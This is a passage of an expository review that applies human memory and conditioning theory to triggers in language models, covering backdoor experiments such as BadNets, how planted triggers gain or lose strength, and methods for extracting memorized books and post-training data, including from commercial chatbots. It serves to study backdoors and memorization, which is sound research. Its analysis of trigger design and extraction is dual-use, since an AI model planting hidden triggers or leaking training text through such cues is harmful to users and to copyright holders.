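| Two unique | 1.62 | 1.83 | – | 0.90 |

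Adding a shared cue slowed people down in all four experiments. Having to look at two pictures or words cannot explain this, since two unique cues took no longer than one. But the shared cue did not cause more mistakes. Accuracy was above 90% in every condition in the table, partly because people practiced the associations beforehand and the analysis excluded those who had not learned them.

Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, found the same slowing in younger and older adults. Their second experiment measured how much people remembered. The 61 participants studied word pairs on top of drawings, then tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first. Showing the original drawing again improved recall if it had appeared with only one pair. If four pairs had shared the drawing, recall was no better or worse than with no drawing, so overload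 canceled the benefit of a closer match. In these designs, a closer match did harm only by slowing responses. The best evidence that additional context reduces the amount recalled comes from part-list cuing.

### Why some match is still necessary

Defenders of encoding specificity reply that a cue can have diagnostic value only if it matches the stored memory. Tulving held that the cue and the memory must be compatible, and that if no such relation exists, "recollection of the event will fail". Nairne and his colleagues agree that some relation is necessary. In the choice rule, a cue with no similarity to the target makes the numerator zero, so excluding every competitor cannot help. Nairne therefore leaves the strict principle of encoding specificity intact and disputes the graded principle, under which more match always means better recall.

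Evidence from recognition tests is mixed. In *Investigating the encoding-retrieval match in recognition memory*, Dewhurst and Knott had people read or generate words at study and again at test. Repeating the operation improved accuracy when each person did both tasks, but reduced it when one group read and another generated. Matching seems to help under some conditions, but its effect depends on what else the person has studied.

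The choice rule also has a flaw that favors the defenders. A cue with a similarity of 0.001 to the target and zero to everything else gives a probability of 1, although such a faint cue should hardly work. This happens because dividing by the total removes all information about how strong the match is. A fuller theory needs a second step that depends on absolute strength.

### How cues combine in the SAM model

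In Search of Associative Memory (SAM), a model that Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin published in 1981, a person first samples an item from memory and then tries to recover enough of it to name it. If the attempt succeeds, the links between the cues and the item become stronger. Wilson, Kellen and Criss (2021) explain that this makes the person more likely to sample the same item again.

In its simplest form, SAM multiplies the strengths of all the cues for each item and divides the target's product by the sum of the products for all items:

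P(i | cues) = ∏ⱼ S(j, i) / Σₖ ∏ⱼ S(j, k)

Here S(j, i) is the strength of the link from cue j to item i, ∏ multiplies over the cues, and Σ adds over every item k, including the target. The following example has one target and nine competitors.

| Cues | Strength to target | Strength to each competitor | Chance of sampling the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.6) = 0.14 |
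| B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 9 × 0.02) = 0.69 |
| A and B | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 9 × 0.012) = 0.77 |

Cue A is more than twice as strong as cue B but about one fifth as likely to lead to the target. The outcome depends on how much each cue favors the target over a competitor. That ratio is 1.5 to 1 for A, 20 to 1 for B, and 30 to 1 for both together. Adding A to B helps a little because A still slightly favors the target. A cue linked equally to everything would have a ratio of 1 to 1 and no effect.

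Absolute strength matters again at the recovery step, which succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−S), where S is the total strength. This probability is 0.59 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.73 for both. Multiplying it by the probability of sampling gives an overall chance of success on one attempt of 0.08 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.56 for both. B, the weaker but more diagnostic cue, is still more likely to succeed than A, although its low strength removes much of its advantage.

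These figures assume that each cue counts in full, however many there are. SAM can also model limited attention by having the cues share a fixed total weight. If A and B each receive half, their combined ratio becomes the square root of 30, about 5.5 to 1, and the chance of sampling the target falls to 0.38, which is lower than with B alone.

The furniture experiment by Poirier and colleagues helps to choose between these versions. People learned the names of four rooms, each with a unique bookcase and a bed and sofa that each also appeared in one other room. No two rooms had the same bed and sofa, so the pair identified a single room. Suppose that every learned link has a strength of 0.9 and all others have 0.02. If cues count in full, the bed and sofa together should lead to the right room with a probability of 0.96, slightly better than the bookcase alone at 0.94. If they share attention,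 the probability for the bed and sofa drops to 0.76.

People did much worse with the bed and sofa. They were right 84% of the time and took 2.52 seconds, compared with 98% and 1.44 seconds for the bookcase alone. The results support shared attention, at least in people, and suggest that two ambiguous cues can work less well than one unique cue, even when only one answer fits both.

### What the view predicts for language models

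In a language model, the main competitor of a latent behavior is the ordinary response to the same prompt. A cue from the training data should therefore have a high activation rate only if it rarely appeared with ordinary responses. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 10,000 examples that all begin with the same fifty-word instruction, and 100 of them show the behavior. A rare two-word phrase appears in 60 of those 100 examples and in 2 of the other 9,900. The behavior then appears in 1% of the examples with the instruction and 97% of those with the phrase. The phrase should be the better trigger, even though the instruction restores far more of the training context.

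The matching view and the diagnostic view disagree most clearly about what happens when the trigger's text also appears with other behaviors. Suppose a developer adds 540 ordinary examples containing the trigger phrase, so that the share of examples with the phrase that show the hidden behavior falls from 97% to 10%. The matching view gives no reason to expect the trigger to weaken, because the phrase still matches the original examples as well as before. The diagnostic view predicts that the trigger will work much less often. It also predicts that surrounding a working trigger with text common to many other behaviors will leave its activation rate unchanged or reduce it, while the matching view predicts that the added context will help.

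Such tests need an estimate of the competitors. The researcher can count them in the fine-tuning data, but a model also has associations from pretraining that nobody has listed. If a trigger fails, a defender could always blame a competitor from pretraining, much as Gardiner's defender could choose the cue after seeing the results. Using a made-up phrase that is very unlikely to appear in the pretraining data as the trigger would limit this problem.

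Two weak cues together may also beat one strong cue. For example, a behavior might have nine competitors and two cues, each with a strength of 0.3 to the behavior, 0.3 to three of the competitors and 0.02 to the other six. Each cue alone selects the behavior with a probability of 0.23, so a tester who tried them separately could dismiss both. If the cues share no strong competitor, together they select the behavior with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a single cue with a strength of 0.9 to the behavior and 0.1 to each competitor.

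This prediction assumes that each cue counts in full. If the cues share a fixed total weight, the pair reaches only 0.36, less than the strong cue alone. The design of language models gives reasons to expect either result. A model converts its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If two cues each add to the same token's score, their effects therefore multiply, as in the simple form of SAM. But in most models the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token influences the current one, assigns weights that add up to one. Extra text can then dilute a cue, much as the shared cues appear to have done for the people in Poirier's experiments.

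## The view that triggers are features picked out by error-driven learning

The matching and diagnostic views both treat a trigger as a reminder of something stored, but error-driven learning could explain triggers without reminders. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, so any feature of the prompt that helps predict a behavior can come to control it, however little the feature resembles the rest of the training context. On this view, the relevant psychology is associative learning, the study of how animals learn that one event signals another.

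### Shortcut learning

Image classifiers provided early examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognized cows in pastures but not on beaches, because they had learned to detect grass. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but much less well in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data change systematically.

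Animals take shortcuts too. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using small differences in color, which surprised researchers because rats have poor color vision.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Shape and location predicted the answer equally well, so diagnostic value alone cannot explain why the network relied on location. It did so because of its design; a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

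Hidden behaviors in language models differ from these cases in how fully the training data specify the correct response. A picture of a cow has a correct label wherever the cow stands. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training data show that a behavior should occur but rarely specify where it should stop. As a result, the model's errors in training do little to rule out an unintended trigger.

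### A trigger of one pixel

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the first backdoor experiments on neural networks. The researchers planted a shortcut by copying some of the images used to train a classifier of handwritten digits, brightening one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changing the label, for example from 1 to 5. Across all 90 pairs of original and false labels, the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of new images with the bright pixel. Its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing on those images would not have exposed the backdoor.

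One pixel is about 0.13% of a 28-by-28 image and restores almost nothing of any training example. The graded matching view therefore has trouble explaining the result, but it fits the diagnostic view because the pixel's corner was dark in every ordinary image.

In another version, the trigger changed each digit's label to the next digit. The trigger appeared with all the labels, so by itself it did not predict any one of them, yet the network gave the altered label on more than 99% of triggered images. A defender of the diagnostic view has to say that the cue was the combination of trigger and digit, which is reasonable but does not explain how training selects which combinations become cues.

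### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the most influential account of how cues compete during learning in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972). In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal repeatedly encounters a cue, such as a tone, followed by an important outcome, such as food. Its response to the tone shows how strongly it has come to expect the food. On each trial, the strength V of a cue changes by

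ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is zero if the outcome does not occur, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, explain that earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue separately. Using the total makes the cues compete, because once they jointly predict the outcome, the error is zero and none of them gains more strength.

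*A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes the rule as effectively identical to one that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, in early work on artificial neural networks. Language models learn from a related error. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training raises that token's score in proportion to the error, 1 − p. The error is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.02 once a cue has raised p to 0.98, so the model learns much less about a second cue that first appears then. But p never quite reaches 1, so prolonged training may still teach the model something about the second cue.

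### Overshadowing

Suppose a bright light with a salience of 0.3 and a faint tone with a salience of 0.1 always appear together before food. With β and λ both set to 1, the rule gives the following strengths.

| Trial | Error before learning | Light after trial | Tone after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

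Every trial adds three times as much to the light as to the tone. Eventually, the light alone draws three quarters of the full response and the tone alone one quarter, although both preceded food every time. The tone would have drawn the full response if it had been the only cue. Learning less about a cue because a more salient one is present is called overshadowing. If a two-word trigger works in the same way, one of the words may account for most of the trigger's effect.

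In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) demonstrated the effect in rats that pressed a bar for food and slowed down when a cue warned of a shock. He divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and an equal period before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. After eight shocks preceded by a light and a weak noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise.

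When Kamin used a shock four times as strong, the weak noise also suppressed pressing almost completely. The rule can fit this result if the stronger shock raises λ so much that even a small share of λ stops a rat from pressing. Other experimenters found overshadowing after a single trial, which is a more serious difficulty because the rule gives the tone 0.10 on the first trial whether or not the light is present.

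### Triggers that need two parts

If the light sometimes appears alone without food, strength shifts from the light to the tone. On the first such trial, the light's strength falls from 0.75 to 0.525. The next time the pair precedes food, the error is 0.225, and both cues gain strength. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, the light is at 0.17 and the tone at 0.74 after twenty rounds, and they eventually approach 0 and 1. The fainter tone comes to control the response because it is the only cue that reliably predicts food. *Classical Conditioning* describes the corresponding experiment, in which responses to one cue in a pair depended on whether the other was also presented alone with a shock or alone without one. For a planted trigger, the rule implies that ordinary training examples containing the trigger's most noticeable word will shift control to the remaining words.

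A developer might also add ordinary examples containing each word alone, so that only the pair should produce the behavior. If the three kinds of example are equally common and learning is slow, each word settles at a strength of about 1/3 and the pair at 2/3. Each word alone still has some effect, but a response threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 would limit the behavior to the pair. A threshold would not help with the reverse task, called negative patterning, in which food follows each cue alone but not the pair, because an animal that adds up the strengths must respond most to the pair.

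Animals can learn negative patterning nonetheless. Rescorla and Wagner therefore proposed that a combination creates an additional cue with its own strength. With this extra cue, the pair can reach 1 while its parts fall to 0. Neural networks can form similar units in their hidden layers, but they may learn simpler features first. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reviews studies in which single-feature shortcuts compete with rules that depend on a combination.

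John Pearce's theory treats the whole pattern as the thing learned. A new pattern draws a response in proportion to its similarity to the old one. To calculate similarity, Pearce squares the number of elements the patterns share and divides by the product of their sizes. Three tokens of a four-token trigger would have a similarity of 3²/(4 × 3), or 0.75, and two would have 0.5. It doesn't matter which tokens remain, though it can matter a great deal under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Pearce's theory is error-driven, but it predicts the same graded response to partial triggers as the matching view. It also predicts overshadowing after one trial. Pearce and Bouton found that experiments with new combinations of cues supported each theory about equally.

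### Blocking

Learning about one cue can also prevent later learning about another, an effect called blocking. Kamin gave rats 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock, then 8 in which the noise and a light appeared together before the same shock. The light's ratio was 0.45, almost the same as for rats that had never experienced the light with a shock (0.44). For rats that received only the 8 combined trials, it was 0.05. When Kamin made the shock stronger as he introduced the light, blocking largely disappeared and the ratio was 0.14. He concluded that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them.

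The light still had some effect on the rats that had experienced blocking. When it later preceded shocks by itself, they learned about it faster than rats new to it. Their advantage came entirely from the first combined trial, the only one that seemed to surprise them.

Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis instead holds that animals learn about both cues, and that the cues compete only at the test. In Tulving's terms, the association with the light would then be available but inaccessible. Kamin's results count against this, because removing the fear of the noise after the combined trials should have made the animals respond to the light, but the block remained.

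A blocking experiment could distinguish the error-driven view from the matching and diagnostic views in language models. A researcher could fine-tune one model to show a behavior after phrase A, then continue training it with phrases A and B together. A second model would be trained only on the combined examples, and both models would then be tested on B alone. In both models, B is part of the training context and never appears with any other behavior, so the matching and diagnostic views predict that B will trigger the behavior in both. The error-driven view predicts that B will trigger it much less often in the first model.

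### Competition between cues in neural networks

Some neural networks show effects like blocking. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Most learned to pursue one object and then, in a second stage, another. When the two objects shared a color or shape, agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature than when the objects had neither in common. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small image-processing networks that learned from rewards, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a language model that learns from text.

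*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the formula for updating memory in DeltaNet, one attention design, matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. Trained DeltaNet models show blocking between associations within a prompt. Standard attention, which keeps every earlier token instead of updating a single summary, does not. Neither result concerns changes to the weights, so standard models could still show blocking during fine-tuning.

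### Differences between recall and model training

The skeptic can also argue that training a model is unlike studying a list. Tulving and Pearlstone's students heard their words once and knew that the test was about that occasion. In a model, each training example makes small changes to the same weights, which store only the combined effect. When thousands of different contexts contributed to a behavior, there may be no clear answer to whether a prompt restores the original context.

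Repetition also supports the skeptic's view. The digit backdoor worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, so the trigger was presented thousands of times. Repeated training can discard features that are merely present and strengthen those that predict the label. This process resembles the repeated trials of conditioning more than a single study session.

Because behaviors share weights, learning one can damage another. Pearce and Bouton note that theories that add up the strengths of separate cues, as many neural networks do, can predict catastrophic interference, in which new learning destroys old. Some backdoors survive further training. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of American traffic signs to misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, which it did more than 90% of the time. After they retrained it on Swedish signs, its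 accuracy was 74.9% on signs without the sticker and 61.6% on signs with it. But the retraining changed only the final layers and left the trigger detectors in earlier layers intact, so this was a weak test of whether a backdoor survives further training.

The recall analogy has the most difficulty with inputs that a computer has optimized to produce a behavior. Geirhos and colleagues describe images that networks confidently label "guitar", though many of them look like random noise to people. The strange strings that Schwarzschild and colleagues found for famous quotations are a milder example in text. An error-driven account predicts such inputs, because training ensures correct responses only to the training data and leaves responses to most other inputs unconstrained. A defender of matching could reply that the noise activates the same internal features as a guitar. That may be true,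 but the reply is circular unless someone identifies those features in advance.

### Recall effects without recall

Despite these differences, the findings about human memory are still useful because error-driven learning can produce many of the same effects. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists verbal learning and human category learning among the model's applications. Cue overload follows directly from the model's learning rule. If a cue precedes each of four words equally often, its strength for each settles at about a quarter of the maximum. Olga and Michael Watkins found a similar decline in human recall as more words shared a category name.

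The rule also explains part of encoding specificity. "Train" gains strength as a cue for BLACK when the two appear together, while an unrelated word that was absent gains none. "White" keeps the strength it had from everyday life. This could explain why people in Thomson and Tulving's study recalled far more words with new strong cues than with new weak ones, a result the strict matching view cannot explain.

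The simple rule is less accurate when old learning survives new learning. If a cue stops signaling food, the rule reduces the cue's strength to zero, but an animal's response often returns after a delay or in the original surroundings. Qiao found a similar contrast within prompts. When a cue was paired with something new, DeltaNet kept only 6.5% of the old association, while standard attention kept 68%. Standard attention also restored a suppressed association when the original context returned, as a recall theorist would expect.

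### How the predictions differ

The features that training rewards affect how well a model handles changed wording. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, to complete facts such as the country of a city. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 92% of prompts correctly with the original wording, 91% with synonyms and 90% with words of opposite meaning. Accuracy fell to 75% with paraphrases that changed the sentence pattern, and to 51% when prompts used the original wording from another kind of fact.

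Nothing in this training required the model to distinguish a word from its opposite, so the error-driven view predicts that swapping in the opposite will still produce the correct answer. The matching view can also explain the result, since the altered prompts kept the sentence pattern and the name of the city. The pattern alone was not enough, though, as accuracy fell to 22% with random words of the right parts of speech. The experiment measured correct answers rather than hidden behaviors, but the same substitutions can test a trigger.

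| Cue tested | Trigger must match the training context | Trigger must point to one behavior | Trigger is a feature that reduced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a trigger | Works more often the more of the original it keeps | Works if the remaining part rarely appears with other behaviors | Works if it keeps the part that gained the most strength; fails if training required the combination |
| Paraphrase | Works to the extent that it preserves the encoded meaning or wording | Works if the new wording still singles out the behavior | Works if meaning predicted the behavior in training; fails if only the wording did |
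| Opposite meaning | Works less well than a synonym if the model encoded meaning | Fails if the opposite points to a competing behavior | Works about as well as the original unless training contrasted the two |
| Rare or common cue | Equally effective if they match equally well | The rare cue works better if the common one has more competitors | The rare cue works better if the common one also preceded ordinary responses, but a more salient or earlier cue can leave it with little strength |
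| Trigger never seen in training | Fails unless it shares features with the training context | Needs some link to the behavior and few links to others | Works if it activates the learned features, even if it looks like nonsense |

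## How much context releases memorized text and facts

Memorized text is the easiest place to start testing the three views, because researchers often have the training data and can choose how much of a passage's original context to restore.

### Extraction by prefix

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Any prompt counts, so the definition leaves open whether a cue has to resemble the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, which became the standard prefix test. The prompt must be the text that comes directly before the string in the training data, and the model must produce the string under greedy decoding. Researchers can run this test on thousands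 of passages, but it tries only cues that match the training context, so it cannot show that other cues fail.

In the 2020 experiments, researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without targeting any particular passage. They then picked out 1,800 samples to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability compared with a reference such as another model. More than 600 were word-for-word training text, including some that appeared in only one document. This method finds text that a model produces easily, so it gives only a loose lower bound on how much the model has memorized.

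Greedy decoding also gives a yes-or-no answer and can miss a passage that the model would produce fairly often under sampling. Probabilistic extraction instead calculates the probability of the whole suffix and counts a success if it reaches a threshold. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* sets the threshold at 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts. For a 50-token suffix, this requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

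The suffix has to be long because a short match may be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, as the accepted minimum. The book study checked its method on a novel published after Meta had trained the models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every suffix had a probability below one in a quadrillion at any prefix length. The method's equivalent of a false trigger rate is therefore close to zero.

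### Longer prefixes release more text

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of prefix length in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the test passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. Each doubling of the prefix added about 10 percentage points. The test passages included an unusually large share of repeated text, so the percentages show how extraction changes with context but don't measure how much of the Pile the model had memorized.

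Repetition and model size had similar effects. Passages that appeared hundreds of times in the training data were much easier to extract than those that appeared a few times, and a model with ten times as many weights completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Better guessing does not explain the difference, because a GPT-2 model trained on other data completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

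These results fit the idea that a strong memory can be recalled from a weaker cue, but they do not favor any one of the three views. A longer prefix restores more of the training context, as the matching view requires, rules out other passages that begin the same way, as the diagnostic view requires, and gives the model more of the features that reduced its errors in training.

Short prefixes can miss most of the text a model has memorized from a book. A tester could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The gains leveled off, however, and some long passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prefix length tested. Either the model never stored those passages, or they need a different kind of cue.

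### A few words that release a book

At the other extreme, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* describes a six-token prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", that led Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the 304-page book, where 1 is a perfect match.

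Schwarzschild and colleagues measure memorization with the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper estimates that the book has a little over 100,000 tokens, so the six-token prompt yields a text more than 16,000 times as long as itself. This figure is not a true compression ratio, because the copy was not exact and the decoding was not greedy. The program also supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

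The six tokens were also only the first cue. At each later step, the model continued from up to 3,000 tokens of its own output, which was almost identical to the book. A trigger can be very short if it only has to start a chain in which each passage cues the next. The opening words were probably enough because few other documents that begin with them are as common as *Harry Potter*. That explanation supports the diagnostic view, although the prompt also matches the training text exactly.

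The compression ratio is a fairer test of the matching view than prefix extraction, because the search for the shortest prompt can return any string. The matching view would gain support if the best prompts always came from the original context. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found odd strings, such as "Iron imper", which favor the error-driven view because they suggest that a cue can work through a few learned features while restoring almost nothing of the context.

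Some commercial chatbots also continue a book from its opening. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the start of a book, typically part of its first sentence, and asked for an exact continuation. If a chatbot complied, they kept asking for more. In tests from August and September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not continue the text when simply asked. The *Harry Potter* figures come from the most successful runs, and most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

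### Text placed before the prefix

In ordinary use, a passage from the training data seldom appears alone in a prompt. Many products search a collection of documents and insert the results before the user's text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether such additions change what a model can reproduce. They randomly sampled 50,000 passages from the web pages in the Pile and used prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, each with a 32-token suffix. They tested each prefix alone, after the most similar document in a collection of 67,655, and after the least similar one. The collection contained Stack Exchange questions and answers, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles.

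Satvaty and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the natural logarithm of its suffix's probability was above −16. At that threshold, the full 32-token suffix has a probability of about 1 in 9 million, which corresponds to an average log probability of −0.5 per token, or a probability of about 0.61. Someone sampling from the model would need about 6 million attempts for an even chance of seeing such a passage. The researchers chose a permissive threshold to study borderline passages, and the overall pattern was the same for thresholds from −22 to −10. Even at −10, a borderline passage would appear only once in about 22,000 attempts.

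The table compares prefixes alone with prefixes after a relevant document. The last three columns are calculated from the reported counts and the reported overlap between the two sets of passages.

| Model | Prefix length | Extractable alone | Extractable after relevant text | Extractable both ways | Suppressed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
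| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 387 | 361 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 317 | 293 | 32 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 279 | 268 | 17 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

Longer prefixes made extraction less dependent on the surrounding text. Of the passages that were extractable from the prefix alone, 75–84% remained extractable after a relevant document when the prefix had 32 tokens, and 96–97% did when it had 128. But the number of passages whose extractability changed did not fall, and in Llama it rose from 35 to 61 because the longer prefixes made many more passages extractable.

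Added text can change which passages are extractable without changing the total. With a 32-token prefix, Falcon had 44 extractable passages whether or not a relevant document came first, but adding the document suppressed seven passages and released seven others. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text suppresses passages more often than it releases them. For relevant documents, this is clearest with short prefixes, but with 128-token prefixes, relevant documents released more passages than they suppressed in both Llama and OLMo.

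Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, though the probabilities for some passages changed a lot. Given a 32-token prefix from the opening of a government report on personal income in September 2009, OLMo had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of continuing it correctly. When the prefix came after a passage about income and taxes in Alaska, the chance fell to about 1 in a billion. Llama's chance of producing the next lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which begins by addressing a "bride of quietness", rose from about 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 6,700 after a document that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence.

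With short prefixes, Satvaty and colleagues usually found that adding a document on the same subject made a memorized passage less likely than adding an unrelated one. In Llama, with 32-token prefixes, the related document gave the lower probability for 70% of the passages that were extractable in at least one condition, and the median probability was about 3.5 times lower. The matching view predicts the opposite, because a related document restores part of the original topic. The result favors the diagnostic view, since a similar document brings in similar words and figures that compete with the right continuation. The effect nearly vanished at 128 tokens, presumably because a long prefix already identifies its passage.

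Some of these passages may not be memorized. In one example, a forum post about a video game, the suffix repeats sentences from the prefix, so a model could copy them without ever having seen the post. Predictable text like this can pass this threshold more easily than the one in the book study, because this one requires an average of only 0.61 per token.

Formatting had a larger effect than the added documents. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside a chat template, which adds special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, extraction fell sharply in all three models. The matching view predicts this drop because the template puts a marker between the prefix and the suffix, where the training text had none. But the marker also strongly cues the model to answer instead of continuing the text, so competition could explain the drop equally well. *Scalable Extraction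 of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) had already identified the chat format as an obstacle to prefix extraction. An auditor who tests a model only through a chat window may therefore greatly underestimate how much it has memorized.

### Formatting as a cue

The same markers can release other text. Developers usually introduce the chat template in post-training, so it appears almost only with post-training examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the beginning of a template: a marker that opens the document, a marker that opens the user's turn, and a line break. The model then wrote questions and answers like those in its post-training data. In one case it reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options.

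Barbero and colleagues used a second model, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, to find such near copies. They estimate that comparing the texts letter by letter would miss at least nine tenths of the extractable data. The average similarity between a generated sample and its closest training example was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with the document marker alone. The score is nearly as high without the template, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the general style of the data, so a high average does not prove that the model is recalling particular examples.

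Exact copies are better evidence. When given a longer template opening, a 7-billion-parameter model called Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Its developers had trained it on these questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but does not directly train the model to predict the questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar leak to recover poisoned training examples.

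The template resembles the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, since it cues a class of examples without selecting one. It shares no subject matter with the text it releases, so it restores very little of any example's context. It works because it appears almost only with post-training data, as the diagnostic view predicts. This also fits the error-driven view, because the template's markers reliably predict what kind of text follows. A tester can use such a cue without knowing anything about the hidden text's content.

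### Descriptions as a cue

A cue can also describe a passage without quoting it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Even when all the fine-tuning examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced passages by other authors, with the longest exact match exceeding 460 words.

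The size of the effect is in dispute. Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but their measure counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper, who also co-wrote the two book studies described above, objects that matches this short can arise by chance. The summaries also supply names, events and phrases that a model could reassemble into the original wording. Cooper argues that Liu and colleagues should have tested the same procedure on books published after the models' training, where any match would be a false positive.

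A breakdown by Liu and colleagues partly supports Cooper. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in exact matches longer than 50 words, which are hard to explain by chance or by the content of a summary. The coverage figures therefore don't reliably measure memorization, but the long matches are good evidence that a description can release stored text.

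The summary triggered this result only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row when given the same kind of prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer-generated stories instead of real novels produced few long matches. Liu and colleagues infer that training on literary prose restored the model's access to text it had already memorized. Fine-tuning may have lowered θ, the level a cue has to reach in the earlier formula.

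The models often recalled the wrong passage. In GPT-4o, 40% of the exact matches longer than 20 words came from a part of the book that the summary did not describe. These passages were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be in the tenth of the book closest in meaning to the summary. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same passage.

This pattern counts against the version of the matching view in which only the original wording works, but supports a version in which cues match by meaning. It also shows that memorized passages compete with each other. If a summary fits several passages, the model may produce whichever one it has memorized best, and a tester who checked only for the intended passage would record a failure.

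### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A fact has no fixed wording, so a tester can ask for it in many ways. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and found that the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of them. Without step-by-step reasoning, however, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 34%.

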